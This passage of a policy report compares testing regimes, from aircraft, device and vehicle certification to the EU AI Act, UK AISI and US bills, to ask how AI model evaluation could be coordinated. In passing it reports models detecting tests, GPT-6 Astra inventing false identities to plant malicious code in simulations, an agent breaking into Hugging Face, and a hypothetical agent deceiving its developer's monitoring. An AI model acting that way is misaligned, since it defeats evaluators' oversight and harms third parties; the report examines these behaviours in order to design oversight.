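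The foreign authorities were more useful once they stopped relying on the FAA. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review. It ran flight tests and simulator sessions, and examined the whole flight control system as well as MCAS. It found that damage to a single bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Boeing had to separate the wires before the plane could fly in Europe again.

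The wiring fault is good evidence for having a second tester. Engineers who had only checked whether Boeing had repaired MCAS might have missed it. But EASA could do this work because it had its own specialists and could keep the plane grounded until it was satisfied. Even then, it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

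### What changed after the crashes

AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reported Ky's prediction that foreign authorities would want a second opinion on American approvals. The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets* reported that he told the European Parliament in 2021 that EASA had "stopped this trend" toward less involvement. EASA would also examine planes from Canada and Brazil more closely.

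The European, American, Canadian and Brazilian aviation authorities still share work by agreeing on methods for showing that a design complies with particular rules. According to EASA, if a manufacturer uses one of these methods and its home authority endorses the method for the project, the other three accept it too. They can still disagree about whether the plane passes. This seems a better way to divide the work than accepting the whole approval on trust.

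The US Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over who serves in their units. The FAA now does more of the difficult work itself. In August 2026, after almost ten years, it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other critical areas.

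The FAA and EASA still work differently. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison by the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA checks whether a manufacturer's final paperwork is complete and looks at decisions in high-risk areas, but doesn't usually review their technical basis independently. EASA officials told the GAO that their engineers do. The GAO couldn't tell whether this difference affected safety.

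The FAA also took back a different job, issuing the final certificate that each finished plane is safe to fly. It stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some planes (FAA, 2025). Their findings were comparable over eight months, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the job to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2026).

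This was a clever way to compare two testers, because if Boeing had been more lenient, its inspectors should have found fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA's did in theirs. But Boeing's inspectors presumably knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and may become less strict now that it has stopped. Both sides could also have missed the same faults. And the comparison covered production, whereas the fault in MCAS was in the design, so every correctly built plane had it.

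### One medical device audit for five countries

A medical device company that sells in several countries may have to show each regulator that it designs and makes its products properly. The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one visit cover the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. It began as a pilot in 2014 and has been fully operational since 2017.

Private auditing organisations carry out the audits. The regulators recognise these organisations, inspect their offices and sometimes accompany their auditors to a factory. The company chooses one of the organisations and pays for the audit. The auditors work through a common list of tasks, based on the international quality standard ISO 13485 and any extra rules in the countries where the company sells. They examine how the company designs its products, buys parts, controls production and handles complaints.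 They return every year and do a fuller audit every third year.

When the auditors find that the company has broken a requirement, they start with a grade from this table:

| Effect on the device's safety and performance | First time | Repeat of a recent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, such as poor document control | 1 | 2 |
| Direct, such as poor design checks | 3 | 4 |

They add a point if the company has no written procedure for the activity, and another if it has let a faulty device leave its control. The highest grade is 5. For instance, a company that has never written down how it checks its designs gets 3 + 1 = 4 the first time. If it also shipped a faulty device as a result, it gets 5.

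The company has 15 days to explain how it will fix the problems, and 30 days to show that it has dealt with those graded 4 or 5. The auditors, whom the company pays, must alert the regulators within five working days if they find any problem graded 5, more than two graded 4, fraud, or a threat to public health.

The grading rules make two auditors more likely to give the same problem the same number, but they can't ensure that both auditors notice it. An AI testing regime could likewise adopt a common scale for dangerous findings, and its testers could still differ a lot in what they find.

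Each regulator decides for itself what to do with the report. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. Australia, Brazil and Japan use it as evidence and can often skip their own inspection. The audit doesn't replace the decision on whether a particular device is safe and effective enough to sell. The five countries therefore share one audit while each still makes its own decisions, and several governments could share one evaluation of an AI model in much the same way.

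Canada went further than the other members and has required the single audit for all but the lowest-risk devices since January 2019. Participation grew slowly early in the pilot, when companies could keep their existing inspections, and quickly once they knew they would need the audit to sell in Canada. Thousands of manufacturing sites now take part. Even if a shared audit saves companies money, they may not adopt it without pressure from at least one government, because they pay to switch before they see the savings.

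The regulators evaluated their own pilot and considered it successful, but they mostly assessed whether the scheme was workable, which it evidently was. Their evaluation doesn't show that patients are safer than they would be with five separate inspections. A mistake in a shared audit can also affect five countries at once, although the yearly visits and each regulator's right to inspect offer some protection.

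### Europe's competing device certifiers

The European Union also lets private organisations check medical devices, but for a long time it supervised them much less closely. National authorities appoint these organisations, known as notified bodies. A manufacturer can hire one in any member country, and the certificate is valid throughout the Union. In the early 2010s there were about 80 notified bodies, and some were much stricter than others.

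The best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. The company's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never examined the implants or the company's business records, which could have shown how little approved silicone PIP was buying. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010 after reports of ruptured implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

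TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. So TÜV Rheinland may have done much of what the rules required and still missed a crude fraud.

Leniency was also a problem. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant that shared some faults with a recalled one. They posed as a company seeking approval and found a notified body prepared to certify it. The sting covered only a few organisations, so it can't show how common this was. But a dishonest manufacturer needed only one lenient certifier to sell in every country, like the company in the earlier example that could choose its tester.

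The European Union tightened its supervision in 2013, when experts from the European Commission and other countries began to join national authorities in assessing notified bodies. Under a stricter law that took effect in May 2021, all notified bodies had to reapply for permission to work. The law also requires surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, and some of the riskiest implants must go to an independent panel of experts.

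The stricter rules caused a shortage of notified bodies. Only about 20 had qualified by the time the new law took effect, and thousands of existing devices needed new certificates. In 2023 the Union gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to get those certificates, so that useful products would not disappear from the market. The number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50 by 2025. A government that wants to certify AI auditors would face the same choice between admitting weak auditors and having too few.

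### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Car manufacturers seeking approval in the European Union used to be able to choose which national authority approved a model and which laboratory tested it. They also paid the laboratory. Once one country approved a model, the manufacturer could sell it throughout the Union. A strict country therefore risked losing fees and testing work to other member countries without keeping any cars off its own roads.

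Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions tests because their software detected when a car was being tested. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. When the software detected signs of this, such as a steering wheel that didn't move while the wheels turned, it switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced the controls, and the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

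The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The group expected these cars to be clean, since American limits were stricter than European ones, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable equipment in three cars. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

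Both Volkswagens passed the California Air Resources Board's laboratory tests. California's engineers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen why the cars' emissions were higher on the road, and the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars in December 2014 and updated their software. California tested them again and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat on the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

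American regulators had also been approving these cars, starting with the 2009 models. Like the European regulators, they relied on a predictable laboratory test. If a dozen more authorities had repeated that test, the cars would have passed every time. The West Virginia engineers succeeded because they used a different test, which the software didn't recognise.

AI testers have a similar problem, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their cars to do this, but a model can do it without anyone programming it to. It can also be harder to spot in a model, which has no equivalent of a steering wheel to look at. Comparing a model's behaviour in a familiar test with its behaviour in something closer to normal use is still a good way to look for it.

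The European authorities also had warnings. By 2011 the European Commission's own researchers had used portable equipment to show that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. The law already banned software that weakened emissions controls without good reason. In 2017 a European Parliament inquiry criticised the Commission and the member states for failing to follow up these signs or look for the banned software. Testing a product a second time does little good unless someone has to explain why the results differ from those of the first test.

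A second tester may lack the authority to act on its findings, as a dispute over Fiat cars showed. In 2016 German officials reported that some models seemed to reduce their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, when the standard test lasted about 20. Italy rejected the findings, and Fiat Chrysler denied breaking the law. Germany had to take the matter to the European Commission because Italy had approved the cars.

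### Checking the cars after approval

The European Union changed the tests first. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass an emissions test on ordinary roads. The test initially allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, which was still much less than many diesel cars had been emitting.

A new approval law followed in September 2020. Manufacturers can still choose a national authority, but every country must now check cars already on the market, including models another country approved. It must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before, so a country with 2.8 million registrations has to run at least 70 tests. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

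Under this reform, a manufacturer still needs only one approval, but the other countries have a reason and a right to check it. The manufacturer also gains less from choosing a lenient authority, because if France finds a fault in a car that Italy approved, the manufacturer may have to recall the car everywhere.

### Voluntary AI testing has fewer of these powers

The authorities in these cases could keep a product off the market or withdraw it. EASA could wait 20 months for answers from Boeing, and the EPA could refuse to approve Volkswagen's next models. Most AI testing is voluntary, and the American centre can't stop a release.

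The FAA had ample legal power and still approved MCAS, so legal power wasn't enough. Such power can even give a company a reason to hide things. Boeing wanted to present MCAS as part of an older function because a new function would have brought more regulation. A company has less reason to hide a weakness from an AI tester that can only advise.

The lack of legal power matters most before release. The West Virginia engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission because the cars were already on the market. Outside testers can examine a released AI model in much the same way and compare its behaviour with what the official tester reported. Before release, they can give a second opinion only if the company wants one or a law requires it.

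## What happens when other countries and US states test too?

A national contact point can only coordinate the demands of its own government. An American developer that sells a model in Paris and Los Angeles also has to deal with the European Commission and the state of California, whatever it has agreed with the American centre. The British government will probably want to test the model too.

### Europe's two levels

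The European Union's AI Act treats models and systems separately. GPT-6.2 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT, the product people use to access OpenAI's models, is a system. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, for all 27 member states. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most other AI systems. Each country must name one of these authorities as its "single point of contact".

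These contact points do a different job from the American centre. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the German one as the central contact for the AI Office and other member states' authorities, which means it mainly helps governments find each other. A developer with a new frontier model deals with the AI Office, so Europe has something close to a single contact for models.

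For AI systems, it is often unclear whom to contact. Countries had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, reports that by June 17, 2026, nine had named both kinds of authority the AI Act requires, 12 had partly done so and six had named none. The European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had eight contact points in April, three of them still awaiting a final national decision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also counted eight in March.

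The two lists don't match. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta among the nine, but the Commission's April list was blank for all four. Denmark is the most confusing case. The institute cites a Danish law that put the Agency for Digital Government in charge from August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from a year later, says the country still has no national supervisor. Perhaps the law covers only some of the supervisory work.

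Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, attributes some of these gaps to delays in updating EU databases after national decisions. In September he counted 72 bodies across the member states and three neighbouring countries. About two thirds of those countries divide the work among existing regulators. Ireland has given it to 15 bodies, with a minister as the single contact, while Cyprus has one commissioner who does all of it.

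### What the digital omnibus moved to Brussels

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the digital omnibus. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

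The AI Office supervises ChatGPT. If a Danish travel company builds its own booking assistant on OpenAI's model, OpenAI answers to the AI Office for the model, but the travel company answers to a Danish authority for the assistant. There are exceptions for areas with specialised supervisors, including medical devices, critical infrastructure, policing, banks and courts.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send a reasoned request through its contact point. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. By then, the company may have released a newer model.

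The omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It did so partly because many countries were late in setting up their authorities. For now, the national bodies mostly enforce bans on certain harmful uses and rules on labelling AI content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, checks the AI that EU institutions use.

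### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check whether the company complies with the law or to investigate a serious risk. A company can't refuse this evaluation, whereas it could refuse one by the American centre.

The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) give the Commission much more access than most outside testers get. It can demand the model's weights and source code, and any access that the company's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that the connection is fast enough to use. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the testers did. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal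 proceedings if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against capture, though a strict reading could leave few candidates.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously so far. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to August 24. These were "simple" requests, which companies don't have to answer. In September, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI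 and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter that urged the EU to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

Staffing may explain some of the caution. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

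### How Britain gets access without legal powers

UK AISI can't compel companies, so it relies on agreements. Companies first promised to let governments test their models at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since signed memoranda with the British government. In return, they get free testing by specialists who may find a weakness before a criminal does. A company that pulled out would also have to explain why, which probably discourages leaving, though much less than a fine would.

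The institute has still obtained access that the public can't get. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports a test of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The models had to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

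In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, according to the institute's blog post on the tests. The results also don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on.

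The institute had already had another worrying result on an American model that autumn. In September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) described tests in which the model invented false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. No real systems were involved.

A British body has therefore told the public more about these American models than the American centre has, since the latest assessment on the centre's page is July's report on a Chinese model. But the December report is weak evidence of the institute's independence, because OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk and the institute's findings supported that rating. A published result that the company disputed would be stronger evidence.

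### California, New York and the attempt to override them

Two US states have their own laws for large frontier developers, roughly those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Both states require documents and reports from these developers, but neither asks to test their models.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, and report any "critical safety incident" to it within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24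 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the governor negotiated copies much of the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The Trump administration wants to override such laws. In December 2025 the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) notes that the June 2026 order on frontier models doesn't address overriding state laws. Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI rules. Congress had passed no replacement by early December 2026.

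### One model, six sets of demands

Suppose Alder, an imaginary developer in San Francisco, wants to give a new model to a few trusted partners on March 1, 2027, and plans to release it on April 1. The model is unusually good at hacking. Alder has signed a testing agreement with the centre, cooperates with UK AISI and follows the EU's code of practice, which most large developers have signed (Meta hasn't).

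| When | Body | What it asks for | Compared with the other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | EU AI Office | Notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 calculations | Different for good reason: the office can't supervise a model it hasn't heard of |
| January | The centre | Access, often with safeguards reduced | Partly duplicates the NSA and UK AISI on cyber |
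| January | NSA | Access for classified cyber tests | Partly duplicates the centre, but uses secret knowledge |
| January | UK AISI | Access for its own tests | Partly duplicates the centre, but adds an independent check |
| February | Federal framework | Up to 30 days with the model before the partners get it | Could duplicate the January tests |
| By April 1 | EU AI Office | Safety framework and a detailed report on the model's risks | Duplicates much of what the states want |
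| By April 1 | California and New York | Published safety framework and report on the model | Duplicate each other almost entirely |
| About every three months | California | Summary of risks from internal use | Different for good reason: these models may never reach the public |
| After an incident | New York, EU AI Office, California | Incident report | Duplicate, with different deadlines and definitions |

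Everything in the three American and British rows for January is voluntary, and so is the federal framework. The European and state requirements come from laws, although a company that doesn't sign the code can meet the European ones in another way.

A perfect federal contact point would reduce the sets of demands on Alder from six to five by combining the centre's and the NSA's. If Congress also overrode both states' laws, Alder would face three. But nobody in the United States would then be entitled to an incident report unless Congress created a new federal duty to provide one.

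### When something goes wrong

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Suppose something similar happens to Alder. At noon on May 10, Alder learns that its agent has deceived the company's monitoring and broken into a German firm's servers.

New York's deadline is noon on May 13. The European code gives five days for a serious cyberattack, so Alder should report to the AI Office by May 15. California's deadline is May 25. These deadlines don't conflict, because Alder can write one report by May 13 and send it to all three. Alder has no deadline for reporting to the centre, industry's "primary point of contact", so the centre may learn about the break-in from the news.

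The definitions are harder to reconcile. California's list of incidents includes deaths, catastrophic harm and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. If Alder's agent had broken in without deceiving anyone or causing serious harm, Alder might have had to report the break-in to the EU but not to California. That difference makes some sense, because an emergency office doesn't need to know about every computer intrusion. But Alder would need lawyers to work out which reports it has to file while its engineers are still trying to stop the agent.

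### Where the demands could really conflict

Most of Alder's extra work comes from repetition. It could face a real contradiction in at least three places.

Export controls would cause the worst conflict. In June 2026, Anthropic was ordered to suspend foreign nationals' access. Read literally, a similar order to Alder would also shut out most testers at UK AISI and the AI Office. UK AISI would have to wait. But the AI Office has gained the legal power to demand access since June, so Alder might have to disobey either Washington or Brussels. It could avoid that by keeping the model out of Europe.

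Logging is a smaller problem. If Alder promised in its published safety framework to log all use of its most dangerous models, and the Commission told it to switch the logs off during a test, Alder would have to break its promise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for not following its own framework. Alder could avoid this by writing an exception into the framework beforehand.

The third problem is secrecy. The NSA may tell Alder that its model has passed the classified threshold, but Alder couldn't include the details in its report to Brussels. The AI Office could run its own cyber tests, but it would start without the most relevant result any government has. California's law deals with this more neatly by letting developers redact published material to protect national security.

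The differences in what each body tests are easier to defend. European law protects people against manipulation and threats to their fundamental rights, so the AI Office has to look at those as well as weapons and hacking. The NSA has no reason to test whether a chatbot manipulates Europeans. A single test agreed by all of the bodies would probably leave out something that one of them needs.

The repeated paperwork is the best candidate for a shared arrangement, and California already allows one. Its Office of Emergency Services can decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then meet the California duty by following the federal rules. So the centre could help Alder without any new legal powers if it wrote guidance that California accepted.

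No equivalent exists between Washington and Brussels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the idea, but the American government opposes international regulation of AI, and American companies make most of the models that such a body would monitor.

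## Which arrangements could give consistency without a single tester?

Governments could make AI testing more consistent without giving all of it to one body. Most current proposals resemble one of four designs:

1. one contact point in front of several government testers
2. one body that sets the rules and licenses private testers
3. one audit that several authorities accept
4. a regulator that tests models and also decides what happens next

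The fourth design still has one main tester, but it addresses a common complaint that the American centre can't act on what it finds.

Congress is considering versions of the second and fourth arrangements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None has passed, and bills still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

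### Several government testers behind one contact

Under the first design, Alder, the imaginary developer whose new model is unusually good at hacking, would sign one agreement with the contact point. The contact point would send the model to the NSA for classified cyber tests and to the centre for chemistry and biology, and then give Alder all the results together. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 already allowed for something like this, but under this design other agencies would have to go through the contact point.

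Mehta suggests splitting the contact point's job for models that companies use internally. The Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the companies' reports, and the centre would do the technical evaluation. Reports would then go to working groups on subjects such as cyber or loss of control, each with a response planned in advance. Mehta presents this division of work as a hypothesis to check with the people involved. Alder might not want to send its worst findings to the bureau that runs export controls, after what happened to Anthropic in June.

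This design's main weakness is that one order from the president could silence all the testers. Mehta would put academics and other outside experts in the working groups, along with some company staff who would step aside when their own employer's case came up. These outside members couldn't force the government to publish a finding, but they would at least know it existed.

### Private testers with a government licence

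The FRONTIER Act is the most developed example of the second design. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan lists it as pending in a House committee. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service.

In the July version, the contact is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would register developers, receive their incident reports and license private testers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Only the largest developers would have to hire one, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes what would happen next:

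1. The IVO can see the company's unredacted records at any time. It judges whether the company's precautions are good enough.
2. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
3. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary determination. This covers development and internal use as well as release.
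4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the government could hardly use export controls again as it did in June, at least if its reason was an imminent catastrophe.

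This design could produce inconsistent results. The July bill defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could weigh these differently, and the company would hire the one it preferred. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which advocates the IVO model, describes a competitive market in which licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet outcomes set by the government. Competition encourages these organisations to invent better methods, but also to use different methods from each other.

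*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece defending the bill, argues against paying the centre to run the tests on the grounds that "the tests don't exist yet". That is an exaggeration, since the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but testers still lack good methods for many dangers. That gap is a reasonable argument for letting several groups develop tests, but a weaker one for letting developers choose among them.

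The licensing office could also be too small, an objection the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes in its title. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and Trahan's July summary mentions no budget for the work. Good applicants may be scarce too. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, an older report from another Commerce agency, found that demand for experts in responsible AI far exceeded supply. A rushed office might license weak testers, or so few that developers have to wait for one, as happened with Europe's medical device certifiers.

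OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company might prefer one federal audit to several state ones, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that the reviews would be lenient. The July bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

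The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, also relies on independent verification organisations, but a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. An understaffed office would therefore hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder can release its model unless somebody stops it, so the same office might let a dangerous model through.

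### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, has weaker controls on testers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically examine a developer and its models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model.

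The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The July FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same thresholds. However, it covers help with chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, while Anthropic's draft, as Politico reported it, covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

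Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right if the alternative is the kind of export control the government used in June. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", and the company could reply that it lost its customers over a security concern the government didn't disclose, and that a court would at least have asked for the evidence.

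Anthropic's draft would allow developers to pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator that reports something alarming could still lose next year's contract, because the developer chooses who gets it.

### Letting somebody else choose the tester

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each company that joined and finance the auditors from the companies' fees. Alder would pay for its audit but could not choose its auditor or drop one it disliked.

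Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases: *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted to help a company could put pressure on it.

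Assigning auditors at random would make that harder. It wouldn't stop a company from influencing an auditor after the assignment, though. In the earlier example, hiding a bad finding was worth 10 units to the company and influencing one tester cost 4, so the company came out 6 ahead. Suppose the clearinghouse also picked one finished audit in five and had a second auditor read the logs. If the second auditor always found the hidden problem, the company would keep its secret only 80% of the time. A penalty of 20 units for getting caught would be enough to remove the gain:

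0.8 × 10 − 4 − 0.2 × 20 = 0

With any larger penalty, the company would lose on average. A second auditor who missed half of the hidden problems would catch the company only 10% of the time, and the penalty would have to be 50 units.

The bigger problem is that companies can choose whether to join. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and if only five or six developers pay, each has some power over the clearinghouse's budget. Congress could make the fee compulsory, or federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that pay it. NIST relies on a similar purchasing rule to get manufacturers to have their cryptographic modules tested.

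Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* describes a similar fund run by an independent organisation. Assessors would need good security and a record of finding flaws in AI systems, and they would work from a list of approved methods that could change over time. The list would probably improve consistency more than the fund itself, since independent assessors can still test different things.

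### One audit for several authorities

The July FRONTIER Act also contains a small version of the third design. Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether a large developer had complied with its safety framework. The auditor's report would go to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in. Each attorney general could seek penalties based on the same report.

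The single audit for medical device makers gives consistency across countries without a single tester. Mehta uses banking as a model. A committee in Basel sets capital standards but doesn't supervise any banks, while national supervisors apply the standards and recognise one another's work. For AI, the American, British and European bodies could agree on a reporting format and a list of acceptable auditors. Alder would then have one test in January instead of several, and each government would still make its own decision.

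The EU might find such a report useful. Under its code of practice, developers of the riskiest models are expected to give outside evaluators free access, and some people think the code implies a need for independent auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A report that foreign governments can read would have to leave out classified results, so the NSA would still need its own test.

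If the one auditor makes a mistake, every government that relies on the audit repeats it. This happened to European regulators when they relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Rechecking part of the audit would help. Suppose the audit has ten parts, one of them wrong, and three authorities each recheck two parts at random. If a recheck always finds the error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If they coordinated to recheck six different parts, that chance would fall to 40%. Either way, the total effort is 1.6 audits, compared with three if each authority did its own.

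### A regulator that tests and decides

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and a discussion draft followed within weeks. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills in Congress. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside Alder and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the centre could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities.

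Evaluators who work at a company every day can learn things that a visitor with a week's access would miss, but they may also come to share the company's point of view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with its resident inspectors at power plants, and normally moves them within seven years. AI evaluators might need to move much sooner, since they would have a good chance of a job offer from the company.

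This design also puts a lot of power in one department, and the White House has already strongly influenced the centre. The draft's defenders can argue that a government tester doesn't depend on developers for business. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises due process. Written findings and a right to go to court, as in the July FRONTIER Act, would make a political decision easier to challenge.

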